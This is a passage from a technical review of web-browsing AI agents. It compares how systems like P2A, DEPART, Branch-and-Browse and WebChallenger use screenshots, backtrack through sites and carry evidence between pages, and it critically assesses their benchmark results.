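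Scoring each page also seems to require an extra model call, judging by the published prompt, although another part of the paper describes a lighter check based on keywords and embeddings (numerical representations of meaning). In tests by Enomoto and colleagues, a screenshot used only about a tenth as many tokens as the accessibility tree. If a model can already read images, looking at every page may take little more computation than deciding whether to look.

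V-GEMS performed better with its visual component than without it, but Wang, Wang and colleagues did not compare the switching rule against running the VLM on every page. Their results therefore can't show whether the rule picks the right pages.

### P2A: the model asks for a closer view

P2A gives the model a screenshot and the page's text at every step, so the model decides which parts to examine more closely, not whether to look. An ordinary Set-of-Marks screenshot has a box around every control, and on a crowded page these boxes can hide small details. P2A draws boxes only where the model requests them.

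The model asks by calling a probe, an action that changes its view of the page but not the page itself. Suppose the "Venue" page also has a floor plan on a canvas, with a "Zoom in" button that is missing from the DOM. The model could use the three visual probes like this:

```
element_focus(ids=["12"], pad="low", ac=true)
region_focus(b=[100, 400, 900, 800], ac=true)
register(b=[820, 420, 860, 460], l="Zoom in")
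```

Element Focus starts from the text. In this example, the text lists entry 12 as an image without a name, and the model needs to find out what it shows. The harness draws a box around the image on the screenshot and, because `ac` is true, adds an enlarged crop in which the model can read "Porto, 6–9 September". With a wider `pad` setting, the harness also marks neighbouring elements.

Region Focus works in the other direction, from the screenshot to the DOM. The model gives the corner coordinates of an area on the screenshot, on a scale from 0 to 1,000, and the harness marks every DOM element inside it. This helps when the layout is clear but the model can't tell which text entry belongs to which item, as in a grid of similar products.

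Visual Registration handles things that a visitor can see and click but the DOM doesn't list. The model draws a box around the zoom button and labels it. The harness adds the button to the text under a new number, and when the model later clicks that number, the harness clicks the centre of the box. (A fourth probe, Memory Commit, saves a note for later pages.)

If o_(t,0) is the original observation at step t, each probe p_(t,k) produces an updated one:

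o_(t,k) = apply(p_(t,k), o_(t,k−1))

After each probe, the model can reason and then probe again or act on the page. If it makes more than ten probes in one step, the harness prompts it to act. After the model acts, the harness discards the boxes and crops because they may no longer match the page.

P2A's instructions require the model to check each element on the screenshot before using it. This should prevent some wrong clicks, but the model could still miss the banner. An agent that has read the text of "Venue" and is about to return to the home page would check the "Home" link, but it would find Porto only if it also looked at the rest of the screenshot.

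### What the probes achieved

Li, Wang and colleagues tested P2A on VisualWebArena's 910 visual tasks. Without P2A, the agents received the page's text and a Set-of-Marks screenshot. These are the success rates (in percent) when the researchers added P2A through instructions alone:

| Model | Without P2A | With P2A |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 38.9 | 40.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 42.4 | 48.7 |
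| Gemini 3 Pro | 54.1 | 61.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 24.6 | 18.0 |

Each result comes from a single run. With 910 tasks, the difference between two success rates has a margin of error of roughly 4.5 points. The gains for the two Gemini 3 models are therefore probably real, but the gain for Gemini 2.5 Flash may be due to chance. Gemini 3 Pro's success rate rose from 64.6% to 80.0% on the classified-ads site and from 51.2% to 59.0% on the shopping site, but fell from 48.7% to 45.0% on the copy of Reddit.

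In one shopping task, the standard Gemini 3 Pro agent had trouble making out small product pictures under the marks, so it kept opening and closing product pages. With P2A, the model enlarged the pictures and found the right product without going back.

Gains were smaller on two benchmarks whose tasks Koh and colleagues had not selected for visual content. Gemini 3 Flash's score rose from 47.7% to 51.0% on WebArena and from 49.0% to 51.7% on Online-Mind2Web, where the 2.7-point gain equals eight tasks. Both changes are within the margin of error.

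When it had only the instructions, the small Qwen model used probes (requests for a closer view) badly and got worse. It averaged 2.6 probes per task, took more browser actions than before, and needed 67% more time.

Li, Wang and colleagues then trained Qwen on successful runs that included probes. The first round of training raised its VisualWebArena score to 29.9%, and two more rounds on its own successful runs raised it to 32.9%. A version trained on the first round's data with the probes removed scored 22.3%. This is good evidence that Qwen learned from the probes themselves and not just from more practice.

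The training tasks came from the same websites as the test, so part of the improvement may not carry over to other sites. On the live websites of Online-Mind2Web, the trained model scored 25.7%, compared with 21.3% for the original, a gain of 13 tasks out of 300.

Training also made Qwen more deliberate. In one task, the original model kept clicking "Add to Cart" from the first step to the 29th because it missed a pop-up asking it to choose the product's options. The trained model read the pop-up, chose the options and added the product. Across all tasks, browser actions fell by nearly a third, but the probes took time too:

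| Agent | Browser actions | Probes | Time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, original | 15.8 | 0 | 203 s |
| Qwen, P2A by instruction | 19.2 | 2.6 | 339 s |
| Qwen, P2A after training | 11.3 | 5.1 | 244 s |
| Gemini 3 Flash, original | 12.8 | 0 | 380 s |
| Gemini 3 Flash, P2A by instruction | 13.1 | 8.1 | 433 s |

The trained Qwen needed 20% more time per task than the original, and Gemini 3 Flash needed 14% more with P2A than without. P2A's gains therefore come partly from using more computation on each task. The 30-step limit counted only browser actions, not probes. Extra time alone doesn't explain the gains, since the untrained Qwen took the most extra time and got worse.

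On a subset of 305 tasks, Element Focus was the most useful single probe. The agent scored 29.8% with Element Focus alone, 27.3% with Region Focus alone, and 31.6% with both. Adding Visual Registration raised the score to 31.9%, a difference of one task. Registration adds little here, presumably because most of VisualWebArena's controls are already in the DOM.

### Hiding part of the DOM

To give Registration something to do, Li, Wang and colleagues hid randomly chosen interactive elements from the agent's text and removed their marks from the screenshot. The elements were still visible on the page and still worked. The comparison used the original Qwen model as the baseline and the trained one for P2A (success rates in percent):

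| Interactive elements hidden | Baseline | P2A | P2A without Registration |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.6 | 32.9 | 32.3 |
| 10% | 22.4 | 31.0 | 26.4 |
| 30% | 16.0 | 27.1 | 22.3 |

With 30% of the elements hidden, P2A led the baseline by 11.1 points, but it already led by 8.3 with nothing hidden. P2A lost 5.8 points when the elements were hidden, while the baseline lost 8.6. Without Registration, P2A lost 10.0 points, so its greater resistance to missing elements came from Registration.

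The test is better evidence about clicking than about reading. The baseline could see a hidden button in the screenshot but had no number to use for clicking it, and registration supplies that number. The test did not target information that an agent needs to read, such as the city in the banner.

Random hiding also differs from what happens on real websites, where canvas controls or badly built menus tend to disappear together. An agent may lose every control in a map while the rest of the page works normally. Li, Wang and colleagues say the experiment measures robustness, not how often such gaps occur.

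### Avenir-Web and Surfer 2: looking first

Avenir-Web begins with the screenshot. The model picks a point, and the harness clicks there. Because the model treats everything in the browser window as one picture, it can use a registration form inside an embedded frame without the frame's DOM. Numbered marks help it distinguish controls close together.

The harness then compares the page's visible text, interactive elements, keyboard focus, address, scroll position and pop-ups before and after the action. If a click or text entry changes none of these, the harness records a failure, and the agent can try again using the page's structure.

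For typing, Li, Hao and colleagues describe three attempts:

1. The harness clicks the chosen point and types there.
2. If that fails, it looks for the matching element in the page's structure.
3. If that also fails, it searches all the input fields, ranks them by distance or meaning, and has a language model choose between close candidates.

For drop-down menus, the harness reverses this order and first tries to set the value with a script. Clicking coordinates often fails on these menus, as it did for WebFovea.

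A failed click is a clearer signal than V-GEMS's relevance score because it comes from something that just happened on the page. But it arrives only after the agent has acted, and some mistakes don't trigger it. A click on the wrong product still changes the page, so the harness would count it as successful. The harness could also count a failed click as successful if an advertisement changed just after it.

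If the model misreads "6–9 September" on a banner as "8–9 September", nothing fails, so it can put the wrong dates in its answer without triggering any of the fallbacks. The fallbacks help the agent operate the page but don't check what it has read.

The direct evidence for this design is limited. On 50 tasks from Online-Mind2Web, using Gemini 3 Flash, Avenir-Web completed 24 with its full system for locating elements and 20 without it. That four-task difference is too small to distinguish from chance. Li, Hao and colleagues attribute the drop to small elements that "visual-only models often misinterpret", which suggests that the reduced agent still used screenshots but had lost the structural fallback. If so, the test can't be used to decide whether an agent should look first or read first.

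Surfer 2 relies on screenshots and cannot fall back on the page's structure. Its Navigator examines the screenshot and describes the next action in words, such as clicking the blue "Submit" button. A second model, the Localizer, finds that button in the screenshot and returns its coordinates. When the Navigator marks the task as finished, a third component checks the answer against the latest screenshots and the record of the run. For complicated tasks, a planner divides the work into smaller goals.

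This agent would see "Porto" on its first look at "Venue" if the banner was in the visible part of the page. It would also have to read the deadline on "Important dates" from pixels, even though the DOM contains the exact text.

Andreux and colleagues report that Surfer 2, using screenshots without the DOM, completed 97.1% of an edited set of 590 WebVoyager tasks and 69.6% of WebArena tasks. Text is enough for many WebArena tasks, so the WebArena score shows that a strong agent can do much ordinary web work without the DOM. The researchers didn't test a text version of the same agent, so the score doesn't show that screenshots are better than text. Surfer 2 also had other advantages, including a planner, a checker, and short starting instructions for each kind of WebArena website.

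The Localizer is a weak point. Andreux and colleagues report that even the best models of this kind fail on 5% to 8% of elements, because of changing content and ambiguous descriptions. If failures were independent, an agent making ten clicks would have a 40% to 57% chance of missing at least once. Surfer 2 can often recover by looking again, but this takes more steps.

Replacing Surfer 2's own Localizer, Holo1.5 7B, with UI-TARS 7B modestly reduced success on WebVoyager, from 97.1% to 94.7%. Cost is a bigger obstacle to using the whole system, since the planner alone can cost $1 to $5 on a complex task.

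### DEPART: a planner asks for visual help

DEPART has three components, each with its own instructions. A planner reads the page's accessibility tree and chooses the next step. A vision executor examines images when the planner calls it, and an action executor operates the browser.

Let q be the user's instruction, d the page's text and v its image. At each step, DEPART works in this order:

(m_a, m_v) ~ π_p( · | q, d)

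f ~ π_v( · | m_v, v)

a ~ π_a( · | f, m_a, d)

The planner π_p produces a plan for action, m_a, and a plan for vision, m_v. The vision executor π_v follows its plan and returns its findings as text, f. The action executor π_a then chooses an action, a. If the planner decides that vision isn't needed, it leaves out m_v, and DEPART skips the vision executor.

On the "Venue" page, DEPART's planner could detect that the text gives a walking time from the station but no city, and have the vision executor check whether the banner names one. V-GEMS can only choose which model handles the page, not request a specific check. But DEPART's planner still has to infer from the text alone that the text is incomplete. If it concludes that the organisers haven't announced the city, the vision executor never processes the banner.

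Hsu, Xu and colleagues compared selective vision with no vision and constant vision. They used Claude 3.7 on 165 WebArena-Lite tasks, which don't require vision, and 114 VisualWebArena tasks, which do. The first two rows are for agents with a planner and an executor but no separate component for vision (success rates in percent):

| Use of vision | WebArena-Lite | VisualWebArena |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 46.1 | 18.4 |
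| Always | 34.5 | 38.6 |
| When the planner asks | 46.1 | 35.1 |

(The separate results for the two VisualWebArena websites give 17.5% rather than 18.4% for the agent without vision.)

Selective vision matched the better score on the text tasks and came within four tasks of the better score on the visual ones, so it is a sensible choice when a user may ask for either kind. On tasks known to depend on pictures, constant vision did at least as well.

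The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of letting the planner choose when to look, though, because the selective agent also had a separate component that described images in words, while the other agent with vision received the images directly. Comparing the selective agent with a three-component agent that always looked at the rendered page would show how much the selection contributed.

Hsu, Xu and colleagues attribute the harm from constant vision to distraction by irrelevant images, but some of their results fit that explanation poorly. When they added vision to a single-agent version, its success rate on the content-management website fell from 40.0% to zero, which could point to a technical fault. On GitLab, a site for managing software projects, the same change raised its success rate from 16.7% to 33.3%, although the tasks didn't require vision.

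How much screenshots hurt performance may also depend on the model. They did not hurt GPT-5 in the tests by Qiu and colleagues, so models newer than Claude 3.7 may be better at ignoring images they don't need.

Asking another model for a description also has limits. Hsu, Xu and colleagues paired Qwen3-4B, which can't read images, with Claude 3.7 to answer its questions about them. Qwen still had to ask useful questions and act on the answers, and the pair completed only 9.6% of the VisualWebArena tasks.

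### What browser tools do by default

Current tools differ in whether they read screenshots by default. Like Surfer 2, the computer-use agents from Anthropic and OpenAI read screenshots. But these agents operate a whole computer, so either company's browser-only tools may have a different default.

In version 0.x of Browser Use, developers control screenshots with the `use_vision` setting. `True` sends a screenshot at every step, `"auto"` lets the model request one, and `False` removes screenshots altogether. The official documentation lists the default as `True` on the agent settings page but as `"auto"` on another, so a developer who depends on either behaviour should set it explicitly.

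Browser Use says that in version 1.0 the model instead writes Python code at each step, runs it to control the browser and reads the output. This version also drops some of the old options, so developers can't assume the earlier vision default still applies.

Playwright MCP, which connects language models to the browser-automation library Playwright, gives the model text by default. Playwright's *Snapshots* explains that each tool that interacts with a page returns an accessibility tree with numbered references for clicking. Playwright's *Capabilities* lists vision among the features that a developer has to enable.

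The vision option adds tools for moving the mouse, clicking and dragging at screen coordinates. Playwright's *Vision Mode* gives the example of a settings button with a gear icon and no accessible name. The model reads the accessibility tree, then takes a screenshot, finds the gear and clicks its coordinates. The settings panel that opens has labels, so the model can return to the tree.

Playwright recommends this mode for canvas drawings, maps, charts and controls without accessible labels. For most websites, it recommends the tree as more reliable and cheaper. That advice is reasonable for clicking buttons, but the "Venue" page has usable links and an ordinary paragraph of text, so an agent could operate the whole page from the tree and never take the screenshot that shows Porto.

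## Returning to earlier pages: stacks, search trees and site maps

After reading the deadline on "Important dates", the agent has to return to a page that leads to "Venue". To do that reliably, it needs a record of the pages it has visited and the links it hasn't tried. Such records range from a short list of addresses to a map of the whole site.

V-GEMS keeps a URL stack, a short list in which the last address added is the first one removed. Before the explorer follows a link, V-GEMS adds the current page's address to the top of the stack (a push). When the new page loads, the explorer quickly checks it. If the page is an error message or obviously irrelevant, V-GEMS removes the top address from the stack (a pop) and reopens that page. Wang, Wang and colleagues place this check before the critic's assessment so that the critic doesn't have to assess useless pages.

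The result is a depth-first search, which follows one branch to its end and then returns to the latest page that offers another. Suppose "For authors" on the conference site also has a broken link called "Templates":

```
step  action                    page now open      stack (top at right)
 1    click "For authors"       For authors        Home
 2    click "Templates"         404 error          Home, For authors
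 3    pop                       For authors        Home
 4    click "Call for papers"   Call for papers    Home, For authors
 5    click "Important dates"   Important dates    Home, For authors, Call for papers
 6    pop                       Call for papers    Home, For authors
 7    pop                       For authors        Home
 8    pop                       Home               (empty)
 9    click "Attend"            Attend             Home
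10    click "Venue"             Venue              Home, Attend
```

The stack holds addresses only, so the deadline has to be in the critic's notes before step 6.

After step 3, the stack doesn't show that the agent has already tried "Templates". A depth-first search also needs a list of tried links, and the V-GEMS paper doesn't describe one. The explorer's instructions are to check the stack and never click a link to a visited address, but the stack holds only the route to the current page. The explorer would have to find the failed click in its ordinary history.

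*BEAP-Agent* (2026), a method for agents that operate graphical interfaces, keeps track of the actions an agent has not yet tried in each state. When the current state has none left, the agent backtracks to the nearest earlier state with an untried action. After step 5, it would skip "Call for papers" and return to "For authors" only if that page still had an untried link.

### What an address leaves out

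Reopening an address works well for pages that people only read, but it can erase what the agent has entered on a page. For example, an agent registering a user for the conference might type the user's name, choose a ticket, and then follow a link to check who qualifies for the student price. When it reopens the form's address, the form may be blank. A filter can reset in the same way. A login usually survives because the browser keeps it in a cookie, but once the session expires, the same address opens a login page.

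V-GEMS's own tests would seldom expose this problem, since their questions ask for facts on pages that the agent can reach through links.

The relevance check can also discard the right branch. If "Attend" begins with visa rules and ticket prices, the explorer may judge it irrelevant to a question about the host city and go back without reaching "Venue" beneath it. Even a small error rate adds up, because the conference question depends on five pages below the home page.

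Banning every address on a full list of visited pages would prevent repeated clicks on "Templates", but it would also stop the agent from rereading a page it needs. Suppose a page about workshops explains that workshop papers follow the poster deadline. The agent opened "Important dates" earlier but noted only the deadline for full papers, so it has to read that page again. The ban forbids the click, and the agent can't pop back to the page because the page is on another branch. It would be safer to ban only repeating the same action in the same state.

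Going back also does not undo what the agent did on the server, such as buying a ticket or sending a message to the organisers. If it buys the wrong ticket and returns to the registration page, the order still stands. An agent that takes the blank form to mean that nothing was ordered may buy a second ticket.

### A tree of branches

*Branch-and-Browse* (He, Cui and colleagues, 2025) stores the actions that led to each page as well as the page's address. Its agent first divides the task into subtasks. To find a shop's best-selling brand in the first quarter of 2022, for example, it would look for the sales report, filter it by date and add up each brand's sales. It revises the subtasks as it learns what the site contains.

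Within each subtask, the agent builds a tree in which every node is a page it has visited and every edge is an action. A language model scores each page from 0 to 1 for progress on the subtask. The agent continues from the highest-scoring page, which may be on a different branch from the one just explored, and considers up to five actions there.

To return to an earlier page, the harness uses what He and colleagues call nearest-URL replay. Suppose the agent has explored the conference programme like this:

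```
open the programme          address: /programme
select "Tuesday"            address unchanged
click the "Tone" tab        address unchanged
click "Tone in Thai"        address: /talks/31
```

Loading `/programme` would bring back the page without the day or the tab. Starting again from the home page would restore both, but it would take longer. The harness instead loads the closest saved address and repeats only the actions after it. If o_j is the page state to restore, url_c the closest saved address at or before it, and a_c to a_(j−1) the actions in between, then:

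Replay(τ, j) = Load(url_c), then a_c, …, a_(j−1), giving o_j

Here τ is the recorded run. In the example, the harness loads the programme, selects "Tuesday" and clicks "Tone". The method works if those actions still have the same effect. Repeating them can do harm if one of them changed something on the server. For example, repeating a click that posted a comment would post it twice.

Two other features save time. While the agent works on one branch, a model examines saved copies of unexplored pages, and the harness opens promising links in advance. It does this only for links with a known address, because typing and selecting need the live page. The harness also records a summary of progress and the actions the agent has tried at each address. When another branch reaches the same address, the agent gets this record and can skip actions that led nowhere. But the Monday and Tuesday views of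 the programme share one address, so an action that was useless on Monday's view might also look useless on Tuesday's.

HintNavigator, a system of several cooperating agents, organises its exploration history to guide backtracking. It records page observations separately from actions.

### What searching achieved

With GPT-4o, Branch-and-Browse completed 35.8% of WebArena's 812 tasks. An earlier tree-search agent completed 19.2% with the same model. That comparison flatters the new method, because a plain GPT-4o agent without any search had scored 23.5% in another harness. He and colleagues also varied how far and how widely their own agent searched, which is a fairer test:

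| Search depth | Actions considered per page | Tasks completed | Minutes per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 23.9% | 8.2 |
| 1 | 3 | 25.3% | 8.7 |
| 1 | 5 | 31.5% | 10.9 |
| 2 | 5 | 33.7% | 11.6 |
| 5 | 5 | 35.8% | 12.4 |

The first row shows an agent that never branches but still has the record of tried actions. It did about as well as the plain agent, so the record alone probably contributed little. Searching added 11.9 points, more than half of them from looking one step ahead at five actions. Searching deeper brought smaller gains.

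Branch-and-Browse took an average of 12.4 minutes per task, 40% less than the 20.8 minutes of the older tree search. These averages cover only successful runs, so they come from different sets of tasks and leave out the time spent on failed runs. Most of the time saved came from examining pages in the background, and replay contributed less. He et al. measured replay's effect on speed but not on success, so there is no direct evidence that restoring forms and filters led to more completed tasks.

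The success rate on VisualWebArena was 32.7%, compared with 26.4% for the older tree search and 18.9% for GPT-4o without search. All of these scores are old, and Surfer 2 has since done much better on WebArena.

### Mapping the site first

An agent that starts with a map of the site has less need to backtrack. In *WebChallenger* (Hwang, Zhang and Padwal, 2026), a program explores each website before the agent attempts any task. It starts at the home page, clicks each element, records the result and reloads the page. The program adds any new page that a click opens to its list of pages to explore, and it records the contents of any menu that opens. It explores only one item in a list of similar items, and it doesn't explore pages whose structure matches one it has already encountered.

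The program follows fixed rules to choose where to click, and uses language models to write short summaries of the pages and their sections. It skips links to other sites, login and sign-up links, and any button that might change something. It recognises these buttons by their type or by words such as "delete", "submit" and "save". A keyword filter can miss a button labelled "Confirm", for example, if the page's code doesn't mark it as a submit button.

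On WebArena, WebChallenger stops exploring two links below the home page, after 500 pages or after 12 hours. For the conference site, the map would include "Venue" and "Call for papers" but not "Important dates", which is one link deeper. At the start of a task, the agent chooses bookmarks from the map. It could open "Venue" directly, then go to "Call for papers" and click through to "Important dates". WebChallenger also has a vision-language model describe all but the smallest images, so the agent could find "Porto" in the banner.

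WebChallenger completed 56.3% of WebArena tasks and 51.0% of Online-Mind2Web tasks using the open model GLM-4-32B and a small vision model. An average task used 270,000 tokens, which would cost about $0.03.

The map accounts for only part of that score. On a set of 165 WebArena tasks, Hwang and colleagues removed one component at a time:

| Version | Tasks completed | Average steps |
|---|---|---|
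| Full system | 58.8% | 7.2 |
| Without the stored map | 51.2% | 7.3 |
| Without combined actions, such as filling in a whole form | 49.1% | 9.9 |
| Without selective reading of the page | 41.2% | 11.3 |

Removing the map lowered the score by 7.6 points, or 12 or 13 tasks, which could be due to chance in a test of this size. The drop was largest on the shopping site and GitLab, and there was no change on the Reddit copy. Removing the map also removed the saved menu contents and page summaries. The number of steps hardly changed, so the map's benefit may have come from this saved information rather than from shorter routes.

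*WebNavigator* (2026) uses its map more directly. To build the map, a program clicks through the site without a language model and stores a screenshot and the structure of every page state it finds. It identifies each state by its address and structure together, so the Monday and Tuesday views of a programme could count as two states even at the same address, if their structures differ.

During a task, the agent writes a short description of the page it needs, such as "page to edit product information". The harness finds the screenshots that best match the description, and a model picks one. The harness then calculates the shortest recorded route from the current page and carries out the clicks, again without using the language model. If no screenshot fits, the agent goes back to choosing its own clicks.

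### Searching the map instead of the site

Branch-and-Browse has to open pages to find out which branch works. *Executable Agentic Memory for GUI Agent* (Qin, Yue and colleagues, 2026) moves most of that search into a stored graph. Its nodes are an app's screens and the actions available on them, and its edges show where each action leads. To build the graph, a multimodal model explores the app beforehand, and software merges screens that look like duplicates. The software also joins pairs of actions that often occur together into single shortcuts, and repeats this until no pair is common enough to join.

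When a task arrives, the system looks for a route with Monte Carlo tree search, which tries many paths through the graph and concentrates on the promising ones. At each screen s, it picks the action a with the highest value of:

UCT(s, a) = Q(s, a) + c √(ln N(s) / N(s, a))

N(s) is the number of times the search has visited screen s, and N(s, a) is the number of times it has tried action a there. The second term is large for actions the search has rarely tried, and the constant c sets the weight of that term. Q(s, a) is the estimated chance of success if the agent takes action a and then acts at random.

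Suppose the goal is the "Venue" page. One of the four links under "Attend" leads there, and nothing under "For authors" does, so clicking "Attend" has a Q of 1/4 and clicking "For authors" has a Q of 0. The 1/4 poorly predicts how often a sensible agent would succeed, but it is enough to choose the right link. When every successful route counts the same, an agent with accurate Q values only has to avoid actions with a Q of 0. In practice, a small trained model estimates Q, and its estimates can be wrong.

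After the search, a larger model checks the best routes once and fills in details such as names. The search happens only in the graph, so wrong turns require no clicks and can't buy or send anything. The final route still runs in the real app.

Qin and colleagues build the graph without cycles, so a single route can't pass through the same screen twice. The conference question would need two searches because its two pages are on separate branches.

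The method scored about 53% on AndroidWorld, a benchmark of tasks in phone apps, compared with 33% for UI-TARS-7B, a model trained to operate graphical interfaces. It used a sixth as many tokens as GPT-4o, with an average delay of 2.8 seconds. Phone apps usually have fewer screens than large websites and no outside links, so the method may do worse on the web.

### When a map is worth making

These are the main results for the systems that search or map. They can't be ranked by success rate, because the models and tasks differ:

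| System | Benchmark | Model | Success | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Branch-and-Browse | WebArena | GPT-4o | 35.8% | 12.4 minutes per successful task |
| WebChallenger | WebArena | GLM-4-32B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 56.3% | About $0.03 per task, after exploration |
| WebNavigator | WebArena, multi-site tasks only | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72.9% | No model tokens for exploration or for following routes |
| Executable Agentic Memory | AndroidWorld | A small search model and a larger cloud model | About 53% | A sixth of GPT-4o's tokens |

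V-GEMS and Branch-and-Browse can start on an unfamiliar site at once, while WebChallenger first explores the site to make a map. Exploring all the websites in its four benchmarks used about 50 million tokens, as many as it would use on 185 ordinary tasks. In the 165-task test, the map saved only 1.1 million tokens. A map is therefore worth making only if it helps the agent complete more tasks, and only for a site that people use often. Exploring the whole site first to answer a single question about Phonetics Forum 2027 would waste tokens.

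A map also goes out of date. WebNavigator finds each button by its position in the page's structure, so a redesign can break a stored route even if the button looks the same. WebChallenger compares a stored page with the live one and rewrites a section's summary if at least three elements in that section have appeared or disappeared. Hwang and colleagues explored the sites shortly before the tests, and WebArena's sites don't get redesigned, so the scores don't show how well an old map works.

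Even a new map can be wrong for a particular user. Lai, Xie and Yang (2026), in *Lightweight Adaptive Topological Layout And Semantic Mapping in Vision-and-Language Navigation on Websites*, point out that the same page can have a different layout for another visitor or at another time, so the agent can't reach some stored pages. Their system, ATLAS, needs no advance exploration of the site because it adds pages to its map as it browses, but this means it has no overview at the start, when a map would help most.

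*DeltaReplay* (2026), a method for phone apps, checks whether each recorded step still applies. If an agent has a recording of someone registering for last year's conference, it can repeat the click on "Register" exactly and reuse the step that fills in the name, but with a different name. If the recorded ticket type no longer exists, DeltaReplay returns that step to the ordinary agent. It skips steps unrelated to the new task. These judgements are estimates, so the agent can still repeat a step it should have skipped.

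### Tasks on several websites

Search alone has helped little with tasks that span several websites. Of WebArena's 48 multi-site tasks, Branch-and-Browse completed nine and the older tree search completed eight. He et al. attribute the small gain to the longer routes these tasks need.

Maps look more promising. WebNavigator has a separate map for each site, and the agent names the site and the kind of page it needs. It completed 24 of the 48 tasks, twice the previous best with the same setup. Switching to a stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, raised that to 35. The test also favoured maps, because the researchers knew in advance which few sites the tasks would use. On the open web, an agent would need a map of every site a task might involve.

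In one of these tasks, the agent has to find a customer's address in a shop's management system and then plan a route on a map website. *WebNavigator* can take the agent straight to the right page on each site. Neither site map includes the address, so the agent has to keep it in its history or notes.

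## Carrying evidence from page to page

URL stacks and site maps record the agent's route. To carry a customer's address from one website to another, the agent also needs a record of what the pages contained, so the model or the harness has to select what to save before the page disappears.

### Keeping what the agent inspected

P2A bases that choice on the model's probes, which are requests for a closer view of part of the page. After each browser action, the harness discards the screenshot and most of the page's text. It keeps the text entries for elements the model inspected with a probe and for the element it clicked or typed into, along with anything it saved with a fourth probe, Memory Commit. At later steps, the harness adds these entries to the model's input, together with each step's action and final rationale. By default, it keeps them for five steps.

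Memory Commit attaches a short note to an element or an area of the page. On "Important dates", the model could call it like this:

```
commit(c="full papers due 14 March 2027", b=[100, 300, 700, 360])
```

When the agent reaches "Venue" at step 7, the evidence from the last five steps would then be:

```
step 2   clicked   link "Call for papers"
step 3   clicked   link "Important dates"
step 4   noted     "full papers due 14 March 2027"
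         clicked   link "Home"
step 5   clicked   link "Attend"
step 6   clicked   link "Venue"
```

Without the note, the deadline could easily be lost. P2A numbers only the elements that the agent can operate, so the model can't select a plain line of text with Element Focus. If the model reads the date and clicks "Home", the harness keeps the "Home" link as evidence, and it keeps the date only if the model mentioned it in its rationale.

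At step 10, the entries from step 4 would fall outside the window. The notes may last longer than the other entries, since Li, Wang and colleagues describe them as persistent, but the paper gives no separate limit for them.

### Most of the gain came before the memory

Li, Wang and colleagues compared several kinds of history on 305 VisualWebArena tasks. Peak input is the largest number of tokens that the agent retained, relative to a standard agent that keeps only its actions and rationales:

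| Agent and history | Qwen3-VL-8B: success | Peak input | Gemini 3 Flash: success | Peak input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, actions only | 24.6% | 1.0 | 42.7% | 1.0 |
| Standard, full pages | 27.4% | 2.8 | 47.9% | 2.9 |
| P2A, no earlier page content | 30.3% | 1.1 | 46.1% | 1.1 |
| P2A, evidence memory | 32.6% | 1.2 | 48.7% | 1.3 |
| P2A, full pages | 33.7% | 3.2 | 49.1% | 3.2 |

With Qwen, P2A scored 5.7 points higher than the simplest agent even without any page content from earlier steps. This gain probably comes from the probes and from Qwen's training in using them. Adding evidence memory raised the gain to 8.0 points. The extra 2.3 points amount to about seven tasks, and with only one run per setting, a difference of that size could be due to chance.

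Gemini had no such training, and its results support memory a little more. Evidence memory accounted for 2.6 of its 6.0 points. But a standard Gemini agent that kept full pages came within a point of P2A with evidence memory. The clearer benefit is that P2A reached about the same success rate with less than half the peak input.

The researchers also tested Qwen with a mechanical rule that stored every element the agent had acted on, plus the two entries on each side of it. This used the same amount of input as evidence memory and scored 31.0%. Storing four entries on each side used more input and scored 30.6%. Evidence memory did better by about five tasks, which is only weak evidence that what a model inspects predicts what it will need better than what it clicks does.

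The notes alone made even less difference. Adding Memory Commit to the other three probes raised Qwen's score from 31.9% to 32.6%, a gain of about two tasks. The benchmark may be part of the reason. If few VisualWebArena tasks depend on a fact from an earlier page, even a perfect memory would barely raise the score, and VisualWebArena doesn't record which tasks do.

### Deleting half the history

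To make memory matter more, Li, Wang and colleagues deleted randomly chosen earlier steps from the agent's history. They left the current page and the state of the browser untouched. These are the success rates with Qwen (in percent):

| Earlier steps deleted | Standard agent | P2A | P2A without notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.6 | 32.9 | 31.5 |
| 30% | 19.2 | 28.0 | 25.7 |
| 50% | 18.0 | 26.3 | 24.3 |

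The standard agent's successes fell by more than a quarter when it lost half of its history. This is fairly direct evidence that lost context causes failures, because the tasks, the model and the current page stayed the same.

P2A's lead is weaker evidence that its memory helps. The lead was 8.3 points both with the full history and with half of it deleted, because both agents lost 6.6 points. P2A lost a smaller share of its original successes, 20% against 27%, but it started from a higher score for reasons that mostly have nothing to do with memory.

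P2A without notes lost 7.2 points, so the notes' advantage grew from 1.4 points to 2.0, an increase of five or six tasks out of 910. Random deletion also differs from a sliding window, which always drops the oldest steps. An agent may have read the first half of a two-part answer in those steps, and random deletion often leaves them in place.

In one task, Gemini 3 Pro had to find an item and fill in a form with details from a reference picture. The standard agent, which had only a record of its actions, repeated the purchase steps from step 5 to step 19. With P2A, the model saved the picture's details in a note at step 2 and used them when it reached the form.

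The trained Qwen model also noted failed attempts. After searching unsuccessfully for the forum "f/aww", it recorded the failure and sorted the list of forums alphabetically instead. Such a note is a memory of the route, so an agent can keep both kinds of memory in one place.

### A summary every five steps, or every step

Avenir-Web doesn't ask the model to pick out individual elements. It keeps the latest steps in detail and periodically condenses them into a running summary. After every five steps, a language model writes a new summary:

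M_k = G(M_(k−1), B_k, E_k)

M_(k−1) is the previous summary, and B_k contains the actions, results and page states from the latest five steps. E_k contains short error descriptions, which the harness adds as soon as an error happens. G is the model call that combines all three. At each step, the agent receives the current summary and the recent steps.

The deadline from step 4 would enter the first summary, written after step 5. By step 25, the model would have written five summaries, and each would have to include the date. If each had a 90% chance of keeping it, the chance that the fifth summary still included the date would be 0.9⁵, or 59%.

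Li, Hao and colleagues also replaced this memory with simpler histories in the 50-task test, where the full system completed 24 tasks. The agent completed 21 tasks with only the last five steps and 18 with the whole history. The researchers attribute the whole-history result to hallucination as the input fills up. The order of the scores fits that explanation, but gaps of three and six tasks are too small to rule out chance. The test also didn't check whether the summaries contained the facts needed for the answers.

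In *M²* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the model writes a short summary with every action, covering what the agent did and what the page showed. The harness adds the summary to a list, then discards the screenshot, the reasoning and the original record of the action. At the next step, the model receives the user's request, the list of summaries and the current page. Chung and colleagues had also added a summary before each action, but they kept the full history.

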